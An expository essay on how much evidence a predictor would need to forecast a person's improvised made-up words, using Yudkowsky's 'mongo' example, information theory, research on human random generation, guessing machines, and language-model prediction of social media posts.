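# What near-perfect prediction of a person's improvised words would require

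## The made-up-words thought experiment and how a prediction is scored

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to everything that might come next. The GPT models behind ChatGPT learned to do this from an enormous amount of human writing. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argued that their ability is not limited to that of the people who produced the writing. He gave several short examples, including one of a person making up words.

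Yudkowsky imagines that somebody asks you to make up random words and you say "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo." A Mind that has heard the first three words, and perhaps also read your entire social media history, assigns a 20% probability to your next word being "mongo". He adds that GPTs are not at this level yet.

Yudkowsky uses the Mind to show that a predictor can be smarter than the person it predicts. The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit replied that a Mind this good at the task would be well beyond superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best human thinkers) and belongs in philosophical thought experiments. Both positions rely on the 20% figure, and how impressive that figure is depends on how well a predictor could do knowing nothing about the speaker.

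### Surprisal and entropy

Here, a predictor is any system that assigns probabilities to what a person will do next. Improvised output means words a person makes up or choices they make on the spot, with little reason to prefer one option to another.

The standard score for a single prediction is surprisal, the base-2 logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability the predictor gave to what happened. It is measured in bits. The result of a fair coin toss has a surprisal of one bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another. Psycholinguists also use surprisal to study reading. *On the Proper Treatment of Tokenization in Psycholinguistics* (2024) describes a theory in which the surprisal of a piece of text helps to predict how long a reader spends on it.

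Yudkowsky doesn't say how likely "mongo" was to begin with, so we will assume a probability of one in a million. Its surprisal is then log₂(1,000,000), or 19.9 bits. The Mind gives "mongo" a probability of 20%, which lowers the surprisal to log₂(5), or 2.3 bits. The difference of 17.6 bits has to come from the three words the Mind heard, the social media history, and whatever it has learned about people who make up words. Together, this evidence has to make "mongo" 200,000 times as probable as it was at first.

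Is one in a million a sane starting point? A rough check comes from research on the sound patterns of languages. Pimentel, Roark and Cotterell (2020), in *Phonotactic Complexity and its Trade-offs*, took the words for 1,016 basic concepts in 106 languages, trained a small neural network on most of each list, and measured how well it predicted the remaining words one phoneme (one speech sound) at a time. The average came to about 3 bits per phoneme. "Mongo" has five phonemes, which makes about 15 bits, or one chance in 33,000. "Morvelkainen" has ten or so and comes out at around 30 bits, one in a billion. (That probably overstates the long word a little, since later sounds in a word tend to be easier to guess than early ones.)

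These were real dictionary words, and people inventing nonsense may not follow the patterns of their vocabulary. Still, one in a million is within the range. If 15 bits is more accurate for "mongo", the Mind needs 12.7 bits of help instead of 17.6, which still means raising the word's probability by a factor of about 6,500.

In the same measurements, a model that uses only the frequency of each phoneme needs about 4.5 bits per phoneme, or 22 for a word as long as "mongo". Adding the rules for which sounds may follow which lowers the total to 15 bits. For example, "blick" is not an English word but could be, while "bnick" breaks the rules of English, so a predictor that has learned those rules assigns no probability to "bnick". Any competent listener knows these rules, and they aren't specific to this speaker, so a fair test of the Mind should start from 15 bits.

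Surprisal scores one outcome. Entropy is the average surprisal of a predictor that uses the true probabilities:

H = Σ p × log₂(1/p)

with the sum running over every possible outcome. An entropy of zero means that the outcome is certain. A predictor with the wrong probabilities does worse than this on average and never better, which is why Pimentel and colleagues treat their 3 bits as an upper bound on the real uncertainty.

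Yudkowsky's 20% does not determine the entropy, because he does not say how the other 80% is distributed. Suppose the Mind gives five words 20% each. If those probabilities are right, the entropy is 2.3 bits. Now suppose it gives "mongo" 20% and spreads the remaining 80% evenly over 999,999 other words. The entropy is then 16.7 bits, only about 3 bits less than if it had spread its probability evenly over all million words. When the speaker says "mongo", these two Minds get exactly the same score. Over a long series the second Mind scores much worse, because its surprisal is about 20 bits four times out of five.

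### Calibration and near-perfect prediction

Probabilities are calibrated when events given probability p happen in a fraction p of cases. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give the example of an image classifier, which should be right on 80% of the inputs where it is 80% confident. Calibration is a property of a collection of predictions, so a single forecast of 20% can be neither calibrated nor miscalibrated.

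Calibration is also easy to achieve. A predictor that gives a probability of one in a million to each of a million equally likely words is perfectly calibrated but useless. Nakkiran and colleagues cite strong evidence that base models, which are language models that have had only their initial training on text, are already typically calibrated on the next token (the chunk of text, often part of a word, that a model predicts at each step). Yudkowsky imagines a predictor that is also sharp, meaning that it puts a lot of probability on the right word.

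Near-perfect prediction needs both. Here it means consistently giving the actual output a calibrated probability close to 1, with 0.99 as the working figure. The table shows how far 20% falls short, assuming for simplicity that the predictor gives the same probability to each correct word in a sequence of ten.

| Probability given to each word | Surprisal per word | Joint probability of ten words |
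|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 19.9 bits | 1 in 10⁶⁰ |
| 20% | 2.3 bits | about 1 in 10 million |
| 90% | 0.15 bits | about 35% |
| 99% | 0.014 bits | about 90% |

A probability of 20% looks close to the goal when measured in bits, since 17.6 of the 19.9 bits are gone. I think odds show the remaining distance better.

At 20% the odds on "mongo" are 1 to 4, and at 99% they are 99 to 1. Going from 20% to 99% takes evidence that favours "mongo" over everything else by a further factor of about 400. Giving a made-up word a 20% chance in advance would be remarkable, but a Mind that could do no better would still be wrong about its top guess most of the time.

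Suppose a real system gave an invented word a 20% chance and the speaker then said it. If the forecast was recorded beforehand, the hit would be strong evidence against blind guessing, which succeeds once in a million tries. It would be much weaker evidence for the 20% figure, because a system with a true hit rate of 5% would also succeed one time in twenty. A single miss would be no more informative about that figure, because a system with a true hit rate of 20% misses four times in five. Selective reporting can also make a lucky guess look like skill. If a million people each wrote down a different one of a million equally likely words, one of them would be right by chance, and others would be more likely to hear about that guess than about the misses.

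Repeated trials mostly show how accurate a predictor is. Over 100 words, a 20% predictor should score about 20 hits, usually between 12 and 28, while a 99% predictor should miss about once. Even the difference between 99% and 95% begins to show, because a 95% predictor has only a 4% chance of missing at most one word.

### What counts as a hit

Scoring a prediction requires agreement on whether the speaker said the predicted word. That can be unclear even in Yudkowsky's own text, where the speaker says "bloombla" but the Mind hears "blaambla". The difference may be a typo, and he doesn't comment on it. The two words differ in spelling and in one vowel sound, so only a fairly forgiving judge would call them a match. He also switches between predicting the next "token", the next "word" and the next "utterance", which are different targets.

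Pimentel and Meister (2024) point out in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* that no single definition of a word is widely accepted. Some definitions go by sound, others by grammar or spelling. This seldom matters for ordinary vocabulary, because a dictionary ties each spelling to one or two pronunciations, but invented words are not in any dictionary.

Coltheart and Ulicheva (2018), in *Why is nonword reading so variable in adult skilled readers?*, analysed recordings of 45 university students reading 412 invented words aloud, with up to ten seconds for each. Everyone read some of the words the same way, but one word got 24 different readings. Readings of "sprauk" included something like "sprunk", "spork" and "sprow". Ulicheva, Coltheart and colleagues (2021), in *Are people consistent when reading nonwords aloud on different occasions?*, had the same adults read the same 50 invented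 words in five sessions and found that individual readers also varied considerably from one session to the next. A predictor could therefore get the letters of "mongo" right and still be wrong about how the speaker will say it.

Going from sound to spelling raises the same problem in reverse, because English often has more than one way to write a sound. In *Spelling Profile Assessment (SPA)*, Niolaki, Purser and colleagues (2026) describe a spelling test for primary school children that includes an invented past-tense verb pronounced "trokt". The correct answer is "trocked", since the past tense takes "ed", so "trokt" would be a misspelling even though it matches the sound. A test of the Mind would need its own rule about which spellings to accept, set before the speaker says anything.

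A looser rule makes a hit more likely, because the probability of a hit is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings the rule accepts. Nakkiran and colleagues likewise add up the probabilities of differently worded answers that mean the same thing. The baseline probability also rises. If the rule accepts ten spellings that each began at one in a million, the baseline is one in 100,000, and a forecast of 20% reflects 14.3 bits of evidence instead of 17.6.

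When a model splits a word into tokens, multiplying their probabilities doesn't always give the probability of the complete word. If a model splits "mongo" into "mon" and "go", and gives 50% to "mon" and then 40% to "go", the product is 20%. But that includes longer words that start the same way, such as "mongoose". If the model gives a 30% chance that the word continues, the complete word "mongo" gets only 14%. Many language models mark where a word begins but not where it ends, and Pimentel and Meister found that many recent studies had not corrected for this. When they redid two earlier analyses with the correction, the numbers changed but the conclusions did not. A predictor can also be sure of the first token and unsure of the rest, so *How Well Does First-Token Entropy Approximate Word Entropy as a Psycholinguistic Predictor?* (2025) counts the surprisal of the first token, any later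 tokens and the word's end.

### Evidence, inference and computation

With the rule fixed, the Mind still has to get its 17.6 bits of information from somewhere, and it can fail in quite different ways.

The predictor may lack evidence. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) models ordinary talk as a chain in which the context shapes what a speaker means, and the context and meaning together shape the words. The context includes facts that are not in the text, such as who is speaking. A predictor can do fairly well on most sentences by working out what the speaker is trying to say. "Mongo" has little or no message behind it, so the predictor mostly loses that help. That leaves the hidden state, which is the facts about the speaker at that moment that fix or influence the next word and that the predictor does not observe.

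A more capable predictor does not overcome this limit. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) includes a proof about encoders, the part of a model that compresses the text so far into a list of numbers. No encoder, however large, can reduce the average error on the next token below the floor set by the observed past. Here, the corresponding floor is residual uncertainty, the entropy that remains after the best possible use of a stated body of evidence. The predictor can lower it only by observing something new.

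It may have the evidence and lack the inference, that is, a way to get from three nonsense words and some old posts to the state of the person talking. Yudkowsky puts most of the difficulty here. Working out exactly who is speaking, in that much detail, seems to him a harder piece of mental work than just saying "mongo". In symbols, the predictor needs

P(next word | evidence) = Σ P(next word | state, evidence) × P(state | evidence)

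with the sum running over all the states the speaker might be in.

Under the formula, a forecast of 20% can arise in more than one way. The Mind may give a 25% chance to a state in which the speaker says "mongo" 80% of the time, with no chance of the word in any other state. Better evidence about the state could then raise the forecast to 80%. Or the Mind may already know everything it can about the state, and a speaker in that state says "mongo" 20% of the time, so the forecast can't go any higher. Yudkowsky's description fits both cases, but near-perfect prediction is possible only in the first.

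Finally, the predictor may lack the computation to carry out the sum. The product of two primes, for example, is complete evidence of what those primes are, and trying every candidate will eventually find them. But if the primes are large enough, this would take impractically long. A predictor of made-up words also has a deadline, because its answer is only a prediction if it comes after "ringa" and before whatever follows.

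## How predictable people are when they try to be random

A speaker's past words are the easiest evidence to get about them. People who try to be random tend to fall into habits, and a predictor that learns these habits can beat chance. Psychologists have measured how strong the habits are by asking people for random digits, letters or key presses. These tasks are simpler than making up words because the person chooses from a short list that the predictor also has.

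### Too few repeats

*Generation of Random Sequences by Human Subjects* (Wagenaar, 1972) reviewed 15 experiments in which adults tried to produce a random series without feedback. Almost all the experimenters found systematic departures from randomness, most often too much alternation. A fair coin switches between heads and tails half the time, but people who try to imitate one switch more often, as if a run of heads made tails more likely.

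Wagenaar did not calculate an overall effect size, because the experiments were too different to combine. The number of options ranged from 2 to 26, the length of a series from 20 to 2,520 responses, and the number of participants from 2 to 124. The experimenters also used different measures, and a series can pass one test of randomness while failing another. For example, someone who recites the alphabet over and over passes a test that only counts how often each letter appears, even though anyone listening can guess the next letter.

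Only one experimenter, Ross, claimed that his participants were good at being random, and Wagenaar suspected that the equipment explained the result. The participants stamped an X or an O on cards, and reusing the same stamp took less effort than picking up the other one. This could have produced extra repeats that cancelled out people's usual tendency to switch too often.

Several experimenters found that people drift towards the natural order of the options, for example by following a letter with the next one in the alphabet. Three research groups found that people became less random as the number of options grew. Wagenaar thought that someone who has to keep 26 letters in mind may choose from a small set of them for a while and then move to another set. A person making up words has far more than 26 options and no list to look at. If they behave the same way, they will keep going back to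 a small stock of sounds.

More recent experiments do give effect sizes. Castillo, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the flaws in human random generation as local sampling with momentum*, asked 20 people to name random heights of men or women in the United Kingdom. They compared each person's sequence with a shuffled version, which keeps how often the person named each height but removes any connection between one answer and the next. In the table, d is the size of the difference in standard deviations, and psychologists usually call 0.8 a large effect.

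| What the person did | Actual sequence | Shuffled sequence | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same height twice in a row | 1.5% | 4.3% | −0.67 |
| Moved by exactly one unit | 22% | 7% | 0.97 |
| Changed direction (from rising to falling, or the reverse) | 47% | 65% | −0.64 |

The average jump from one height to the next was also only about half as large as in the shuffled sequences.

In a second experiment, 20 people first learned a set of unfamiliar syllables arranged in a row or a grid and then tried to produce them in random order. They repeated a syllable 4% of the time, compared with 15% if the syllables had been shuffled. With the row, they favoured neighbouring syllables (46% of moves, compared with 29% if shuffled). With the grid, Castillo and colleagues found no clear preference for neighbours.

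People avoid repeats even with material they have only just learned, but their habit of moving to a neighbouring option depends on how the options are arranged. Made-up words have no agreed arrangement, so a predictor would have to find out which words or sounds are close together for each speaker.

### Where the habits come from

People may struggle to be random partly because they have the wrong idea of what randomness looks like. When Wagenaar asked people to pick out the truly random series from a set, they generally failed, preferring series with too many alternations. Baddeley and Cook both reported that people could choose correctly, but Baddeley published no data on this, and Cook's test was too easy because the other series were obviously non-random.

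Forgetting is another possible cause, since people can't balance their choices if they lose track of them. *The role of the working memory storage component in a random-like series generation* tested this by letting people see their past choices, and found that this kept performance high for longer but did not raise overall randomness.

Castillo and colleagues propose that the habits come from local sampling, in which each new answer starts from the last one. Suppose somebody has just said 170 cm. A nearby height comes to mind, perhaps 173, and they are more likely to accept it if it is a common height. If they accept it, the next search starts from 173. In the version that best fitted the data, the search also has momentum, so a person who has just gone up tends to keep going up.

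The evidence for momentum comes from the middle of the range, where people can move either up or down. If they only favored small steps, they would change direction there about half the time. In the heights experiment, they did so 41% of the time.

An older theory holds that people use learned routines, such as counting upwards, and change routine when the series starts to look too regular. Castillo and colleagues tested this theory against local sampling by asking each person for heights under two conditions. In one, every height was supposed to be equally likely, and in the other, each height was supposed to come up as often as it does in real life. When asked to follow real life, most participants named average heights more often, as local sampling predicts. A person who is only trying to be unpredictable has no reason to do this.

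Local sampling was the best model for 14 of the 20 people in the first condition and 15 of the 20 in the second. But for the row of syllables, the model of learned routines was best for 19 of the 20, mainly because it reproduced how seldom people repeat themselves. Castillo and colleagues think this comparison gives the routines model an advantage, because it assumes that people can develop routines for new syllables within a short session. The experiments therefore provide good support for local sampling as an explanation, but they do not establish that it is the cause.

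If it is the cause, a predictor needs to know the speaker's last answer, the direction they were moving in, what they consider close to that answer, and how common they think each option is.

### Personal habits

Everybody avoids repeats, but people also have habits of their own. In *Analysing Humanly Generated Random Number Sequences* (2012), Schulz, Schmalbach and colleagues used these habits to predict individual digits. Twenty students each produced two series of 300 digits from 1 to 9, at one digit per second, with a seven-minute rest in between. A program learned a student's patterns from one series and predicted the other, one digit at a time.

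The program gave partial credit to near matches, because a student who keeps returning to 2, 1, 9, 6 may sometimes insert another digit or swap two of them. A program that required exact matches would hardly ever find one, since there are 531,441 possible patterns of six digits and a series of 300 digits contains only 295 of them.

Blindly guessing a student's next digit is right 11% of the time. Always guessing the student's favourite digit was right 14% of the time. Predictions based on the previous seven digits were right 27% of the time on average, with accuracy for individual students ranging from 14% to 46%.

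A hit rate of 27% is more than twice chance, but it removes very little uncertainty. Nine equally likely digits have an entropy of 3.17 bits. If a predictor assigns 27% to its best guess and divides the rest evenly among the other eight digits, its average surprisal is 3.03 bits, only 0.14 bits lower. For the most predictable student, at 46%, the reduction is 0.55 bits. A predictor with good second and third guesses would reduce uncertainty further, but the researchers counted only exact hits.

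In *A cognitive fingerprint in human random number generation*, Schulz, Baier and colleagues (2021) used similar patterns to recognise people. Each of 115 adults produced two series of 300 digits, about 40 minutes apart, and the method measured how alike two series were. When it compared a pair of series from one person with a pair from two different people, it rated the same-person pair as more alike 96.5% of the time. Using favourite digits alone, the figure was 91.8%. Twenty people produced another series a week later, and recognition was only slightly worse, though the group was too small to rule out a real decline.

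Recognising a person is much easier than predicting their next digit, because recognition uses the whole series. Suppose someone says "seven" 15% of the time instead of 11%. Over 300 digits, they would say it about 45 times instead of 33, which is enough to notice. The same habit gives a predictor an advantage of only four percentage points on the next digit. A system that can tell who is speaking from a few hundred made-up words might still be poor at guessing the next one.

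In the 2021 experiment, Schulz and colleagues also checked whether people used the digits of their own birth dates, telephone numbers or postal codes unusually often or seldom. They found no sign of it, although they had telephone numbers and postal codes for only 20 people. A sample of someone's earlier attempts to be random would have helped to predict their digits, but knowing these personal numbers would not.

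### How a guessing machine works

A simple machine can exploit these habits without modeling their causes. It counts which choices followed each recent pattern and predicts the most common one.

Suppose someone is trying to type the letters f and d at random and has typed

f d f d d f d f f d f d d f

The machine goes through the series and notes which key came after each pair of neighbouring keys.

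| Last two keys | Followed by f | Followed by d | Next bet after this pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| f d | 3 | 2 | f |
| d f | 1 | 3 | d |
| d d | 2 | 0 | f |
| f f | 0 | 1 | d |

The last two keys are "d f". The typist has followed that pair with d three times and with f once, so the machine predicts d. All four predictions in the table are that the typist will switch keys, so the machine has detected the excess alternation without being programmed to look for it.

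Three times out of four is 75%, but four cases are too few for a reliable estimate. Four tosses of a fair coin split 3–1 or 4–0 over 60% of the time. A standard correction adds one to each count, which turns 3 and 1 into 4 and 2 and gives d a probability of 67%. The machine updates its counts after every keystroke, so its estimates improve as long as the typist keeps the same habits.

Longer patterns can capture more complicated habits, but they take longer to learn because there are more of them. With two keys, f and d, there are four possible pairs and 32 possible patterns of five. *Aaronson Oracle*, a short program by the GitHub user aglove2189 (2023), counts how often f and d follow each five-key pattern.

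It is named after the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who described in *PHYS771 Lecture 18* a program he had written for a class at Berkeley. He said it was easy to predict the next key about 70% of the time, and that the program was right 70% to 80% of the time when he challenged people to beat it. Aaronson could not beat it himself, even though he knew exactly how it worked. One student held it to exactly 50% and said he "just used his free will." These figures are rough because Aaronson did not say how many people played or how many keys they pressed.

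The Bell Labs engineers David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon each built a machine of this kind in the 1950s. Both machines played matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) explains the rules the machines followed.

Hagelbarger's machine, SEER, sorts each play into one of eight situations, based on whether it won or lost the play before last, whether it then repeated its choice or switched, and whether it won or lost the last play. For each situation, a counter that runs from −3 to +3 goes up when repeating would have won and down when switching would have won. Because the counter stops at 3 in either direction, a long run of old results can't outweigh what the opponent is doing now.

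SEER also checks whether it won its last two plays in the same situation. If it won both, it follows the counter. If it won only one, it follows the counter with odds of three to one. If it lost both, it chooses at random, which limits its losses when the opponent has changed habits.

Shannon's machine is simpler. It uses the same eight situations, defined from the human player's side, and records only what the player did the last two times each one occurred. Suppose the player has just won, repeated their choice and won again. If they switched the last two times this happened, the machine predicts another switch. If they switched once and repeated once, it guesses at random. This takes two bits of memory per situation, or 16 bits in total.

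With those 16 bits the machine "beat all comers", according to a South China Morning Post review of a book by William Poundstone. Mother Jones' *How Understanding Randomness Will Give You Mind-Reading Powers* (2014) reports that Shannon was the only person tested who could beat it. Neither account gives a percentage, so both are weak evidence of how predictable the players were.

Shannon's machine beat another machine, SEER, by about 55 to 45 over several thousand games. When Breazu and colleagues simulated the two machines, Shannon's won by an average of 55.8 to 44.2 over 100 plays. They also wrote a program that looks for longer patterns, which beat Shannon's machine by about 57 to 43. These scores compare the machines with each other and don't measure how often any of them guesses a person's choice. The new program usually beat its human opponents too, but Breazu and colleagues did not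 publish those scores because they varied so much from person to person.

People can also unlearn the habits that these machines depend on. Neuringer (1986), in *Can People Behave "Randomly?"*, asked students to type random sequences of two numbers. At first every student's sequence differed significantly from random. After feedback on five or ten statistical measures, their sequences were indistinguishable from a computer's random numbers on those measures, though a different measure might still have revealed a pattern.

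Even without such training, people may depart from randomness less than they first appear to. In *A Re-Examination of "Bias" in Human Randomness Perception*, people's two-option sequences looked clearly biased on one standard measure but close to random on others.

### From key presses to made-up words

None of these experiments asked anyone to invent a word, so applying their results to "mongo" is an extrapolation. The results may still carry over in part, because people who try to be random draw on what they know. *Noise in Cognition* describes research in which people gave random examples of real-world quantities, such as American football scores, and reproduced quite fine details of how often each value occurs. People who make up words probably draw similarly on the sounds of words they know.

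The rules about which sounds can follow which, called phonotactics, are a matter of degree. English speakers usually accept "bwick" as a possible word, but they find it less natural than "blick" and more natural than "bnick". A predictor can therefore assign higher probability to words that sound more natural.

The rules also differ between languages. In Mandarin, only two consonants can end a syllable. In languages with vowel harmony, the vowels in a word have to resemble each other, so hearing one helps predict the next. Pimentel and colleagues found that languages with more predictable sounds tend to have longer words, with a correlation of −0.74 between bits per sound and average word length. So the individual sounds of a made-up word could be easier to guess in one language than in another without the whole word being much easier to guess.

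The 15-bit baseline for a five-sound word like "mongo" equals the entropy of 15 fair coin tosses, so the word can be treated as 15 choices between two options and compared with the key-press results. The table shows the chance of getting the whole word right if the predictor has the same hit rate on each choice.

| Hit rate on each choice | Chance of getting all 15 right |
|---|---|
| 50% (blind guessing) | 1 in 33,000 |
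| 70% | 0.5% |
| 80% | 3.5% |
| 90% | 21% |
| 99% | 86% |

A predictor that matched the usual 70% accuracy of Aaronson's program on each choice would get the whole word right about once in 210 attempts, which is over 150 times better than chance. Getting the whole word right 20% of the time, about 40 times as often as that predictor, would require about 90% accuracy on each choice. Near-perfect prediction, at 99% for the whole word, would require about 99.93% accuracy on each choice.

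The 0.5% is also the probability of the word the predictor ranks most likely, and the speaker will usually say a different one. A 70% hit rate reduces the average surprisal by only 0.12 bits per choice, or 1.8 bits over the whole word. That leaves 13.2 bits, equivalent to a probability of about one in 10,000 for the word the speaker actually says. The Mind's surprisal on "mongo" was only 2.3 bits.

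The comparison may make the Mind's task look too easy, because a key-press program can watch the same two keys for as long as the person keeps typing, while the Mind has heard only three words. But habits in made-up words could be stronger than habits in key presses. "Ringa" and "mongo" both have two syllables, with "ng" in the middle and a vowel at the end. Suppose the Mind noticed this form in "ringa" and was somehow certain that the next word would share it. With about 20 consonants to start the word and five letters for each of the two vowels, there would be about 500 possibilities. If they were all equally likely, "mongo" would have a probability of about 0.2%, and the Mind would need other evidence to make it 100 times more probable.

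## What a person's past writing reveals about their next word

Yudkowsky suggests that some of that other evidence might come from the speaker's entire social media history, which the Mind may have read. How much this could help depends on how closely a person's old posts are connected to their next word, and information theory has a measure for this.

### Mutual information

The mutual information between an archive A and the next word W is the amount by which knowing the archive lowers the entropy of the word:

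I(W; A) = H(W) − H(W | A)

H(W) is the entropy without the archive, and H(W | A) is the residual uncertainty with it.

Suppose half of all speakers make up words by picking evenly from 1,000 Finnish-sounding forms, and the other half pick evenly from 1,000 Italian-sounding forms. Without information about the speaker, there are 2,000 equally likely words, or about 11 bits of uncertainty. If the archive shows which group the speaker belongs to, 1,000 words remain, or about 10 bits. The mutual information between the archive and the word is therefore one bit. If the archive has no other connection to the word, reading ten times as many posts won't add anything. Even an ideal Bayesian predictor, which weighs every possible explanation of the evidence correctly, can't gain more than that one bit.

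The limit applies to the average over many speakers and words, and a single word can benefit much more. If someone's old posts are full of stories about a hamster called Mongo, the archive might make "mongo" thousands of times more probable for that speaker while being useless for most others. Raising the word's probability from its 15-bit baseline to 20% takes 12.7 bits. The mutual information could still be very low if gains that large were rare, but not if they occurred for speaker after speaker.

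### An upper bound from Twitter

Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2019), in *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, estimated how much uncertainty remains about a Twitter user's next word when the user's earlier posts are known. They started with 927 people who wrote in English and had between 50 and 500 followers, then added the 15 accounts that each of them mentioned most often. The reported total of 13,905 users is exactly 927 times 15, so it seems to leave out the original 927. The data contained 30.9 million posts, excluding retweets, with at most 3,200 from any one account.

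Their method looks for repetition. At each word, it finds the shortest run of words starting there that the user has not written before. Take someone who writes "I love my dog" and later "I love my cat". At the second "I", the run "I love my" is old and "I love my cat" is new, so the length is four. The entropy estimate is

h = log₂(N) / average run length

where N is the number of words in the text. Repetitive writers have long runs and therefore low entropy. The average user in the sample had written about 26,800 words, which makes log₂(N) 14.7 bits.

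Most users' writing measured between 5.5 and 8 bits per word, and 6.6 was typical. For a writer with 26,800 words, 6.6 bits corresponds to an average run of just over two words. The same method gave 5.87 bits per word for a text by Hemingway and 7.06 for one by Joyce.

To turn entropy into a limit on correct guesses, Bagrow and colleagues used Fano's inequality. Imagine finding out the next word in two steps. You learn whether the predictor's best guess was right, and if it was wrong, you learn which of the other words it was. If the guess is right with probability q and there are V possible words, then

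H(W | A) ≤ h(q) + (1 − q) × log₂(V − 1)

Here h(q) is the entropy of the yes-or-no question of whether the guess was right, which is at most one bit. With a vocabulary of 5,000 words, log₂(4,999) is 12.3 bits. At q = 54%, the right-hand side is 1.0 + 0.46 × 12.3, or about 6.6 bits, just enough to match the entropy of a typical user. At q = 60%, it falls to 5.9 bits, which is below that entropy, so no predictor with this evidence could be right 60% of the time.

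Bagrow and colleagues calculated an upper bound for each user using that person's own vocabulary, which averaged 5,207 words. The mean upper bound was about 53%. The table shows how low the remaining entropy must be for a predictor to do better, again with a vocabulary of 5,000 words.

| Share of guesses that are right | Most entropy that can remain |
|---|---|
| 20% | 10.6 bits |
| 54% | 6.6 bits |
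| 90% | 1.7 bits |
| 99% | 0.20 bits |

The inequality gives 53% as an upper limit on accuracy, which a predictor could reach only if one word is very likely and all the others are equally unlikely. The measured entropy of 6.6 bits is also compatible with accuracy as low as 1%, which is the best a predictor could do for a writer who always chooses evenly among 97 words.

Adding the posts of 15 contacts to a user's own raised the bound on prediction accuracy by 6.9 percentage points. The posts of eight or nine contacts alone gave a bound as high as the user's own past posts did. Bagrow and colleagues fitted a curve to estimate the bound for an unlimited number of contacts, and got 61% from contacts' posts alone and 64% with the user's own past posts included.

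Much of this predictability has little to do with the individual. When random strangers replaced the user's real contacts as a control, the bound levelled off at 51%, nearly as high as the 53% from the user's own writing, although it took many strangers' posts to reach that level. Common English words and phrases probably account for most of the 51%, and a predictor of made-up words can't rely on those.

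### Why the bound does not apply to invented words

The formula gives the true entropy if the user's writing habits stay the same and the text is long enough. In these data, the estimate stabilized after about 1,000 posts. It uses only the user's past posts, so the 53% limit doesn't apply to a predictor that has also learned English from other sources.

The method fails altogether for invented words. A word that has never appeared before always has a run length of one, however easy it was to guess. For "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo", the formula therefore gives log₂(4), or 2 bits per word. If the same speaker goes on to make up 1,000 different words, it gives about 10 bits per word. The result depends only on the length of the list, not on the sounds inside the words, where most of the regularity would be.

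A separate problem is that Fano's inequality requires a list of possible words. In the Twitter calculation, the list is the user's own vocabulary, which doesn't include newly invented words. A longer list could include them, but it would weaken the limit the inequality puts on prediction. Suppose the entropy of the next invented word is 15 bits, the baseline for "mongo". With a million possible words, the inequality caps the hit rate at 29%. With a billion billion, the cap is 76%, even though the entropy is still 15 bits. As the list grows without limit, the cap approaches 100%.

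### The same question with language models

An upper bound doesn't measure how well any actual predictor does. Remeli, Hardt and Williamson (2024) copied the design of the Twitter study in *Limits to Predicting Online Speech Using Large Language Models*, but used language models to make the predictions. They collected 6.25 million posts from 5,102 people and the accounts around them. For each person, they measured how much probability a model gave to 250 of that person's posts, first with no context and then with 250 earlier posts by the same person, by the accounts that person mentioned most, or by strangers.

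Without context, the language models needed between 1.5 and 2 bits per character to predict a person's posts, and most people were harder to predict than three financial news accounts. Adding the person's own past posts helped most, followed by posts from their contacts and then posts from strangers. With the person's own past posts, the largest model, Llama-2 with 70 billion parameters, needed 1.12 bits per character.

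If a word averages about five and a half characters including the space, 1.12 bits per character is 6.2 bits per word. That is close to the 6.6 bits from the repetition method, though the two groups processed the text differently and the agreement may be partly luck. If the largest model's score without context is 1.5 bits per character, a person's own posts lower it by roughly 0.4 bits per character, or 2 bits per word.

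Even these 2 bits probably overstate what the posts reveal about the person. Strangers' posts also helped, partly by showing the models what a tweet looks like and where the hashtags and @-mentions go, information an ideal predictor would already have. After Remeli and colleagues trained the smaller models on ten million tweets, adding context to the prompt mostly stopped helping. Further training on a person's own posts still improved predictions, more than training on the posts of contacts or strangers did.

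The two studies differ on how much a user's contacts reveal. Bagrow and colleagues' upper bound suggested that contacts' posts could together reveal as much as the user's own, but the language models always did better with the user's own posts, and adding contacts' posts didn't significantly improve their predictions. This doesn't refute the bound, because a better predictor might still extract more. The comparison is also uneven, since Bagrow and colleagues used up to 3,200 posts from each contact, while the language models were given 250 from all contacts combined.

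The models are old, and larger ones did better in the experiment, so a current model would probably need fewer bits. But a saving of 2 bits would still leave a large gap, raising the probability of "mongo" only from one in 33,000 to about one in 8,000. That also assumes that old posts help as much with nonsense as with ordinary words, which nobody has shown.

### Digital twins

Some researchers have tried to predict a person's survey answers instead of their words. They use a "digital twin", which here means a language model that is given a file on one person and asked to answer new questions as that person would. This is much easier than predicting improvised words, because a survey question usually has only a handful of possible answers.

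Early results looked good. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) built twins of over 2,000 Americans from their answers to more than 500 questions. The twins scored 71.7% on questions left out of the file, which was 87.7% of the score people got when their own answers were compared with their earlier ones. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains that researchers divide by people's own consistency so that 100% means the twin matches the person as well as the person matches their own answers two weeks later. The people's own score here works out to about 82%, so even a perfect record of their earlier answers would not have predicted exactly what they answered next.

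*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) adds the missing comparison with a model that knows nothing about the individual. The researchers invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article. Accuracy here measures how close the twin's answer is to the person's. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 83%.

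| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| Nothing (the model's usual answers) | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.20 |

Giving the twins a person's answers to hundreds of questions about personality, reasoning and economic choices improved their accuracy by 1.4 percentage points over giving them no information about the person, and by a statistically insignificant 0.2 points over giving them only demographics such as age, sex and income. The answers helped more with correlation, which measures whether the twins put people in the right order, for example by giving higher answers for people who did answer higher. But a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people.

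Social media posts may be an even weaker source. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave four language models a person's Facebook posts and asked them to fill in a 60-question personality test as that person. The answers were not consistently more accurate with the posts than without them, and longer samples didn't reliably help. The models often gave middling answers for people whose real scores were extreme.

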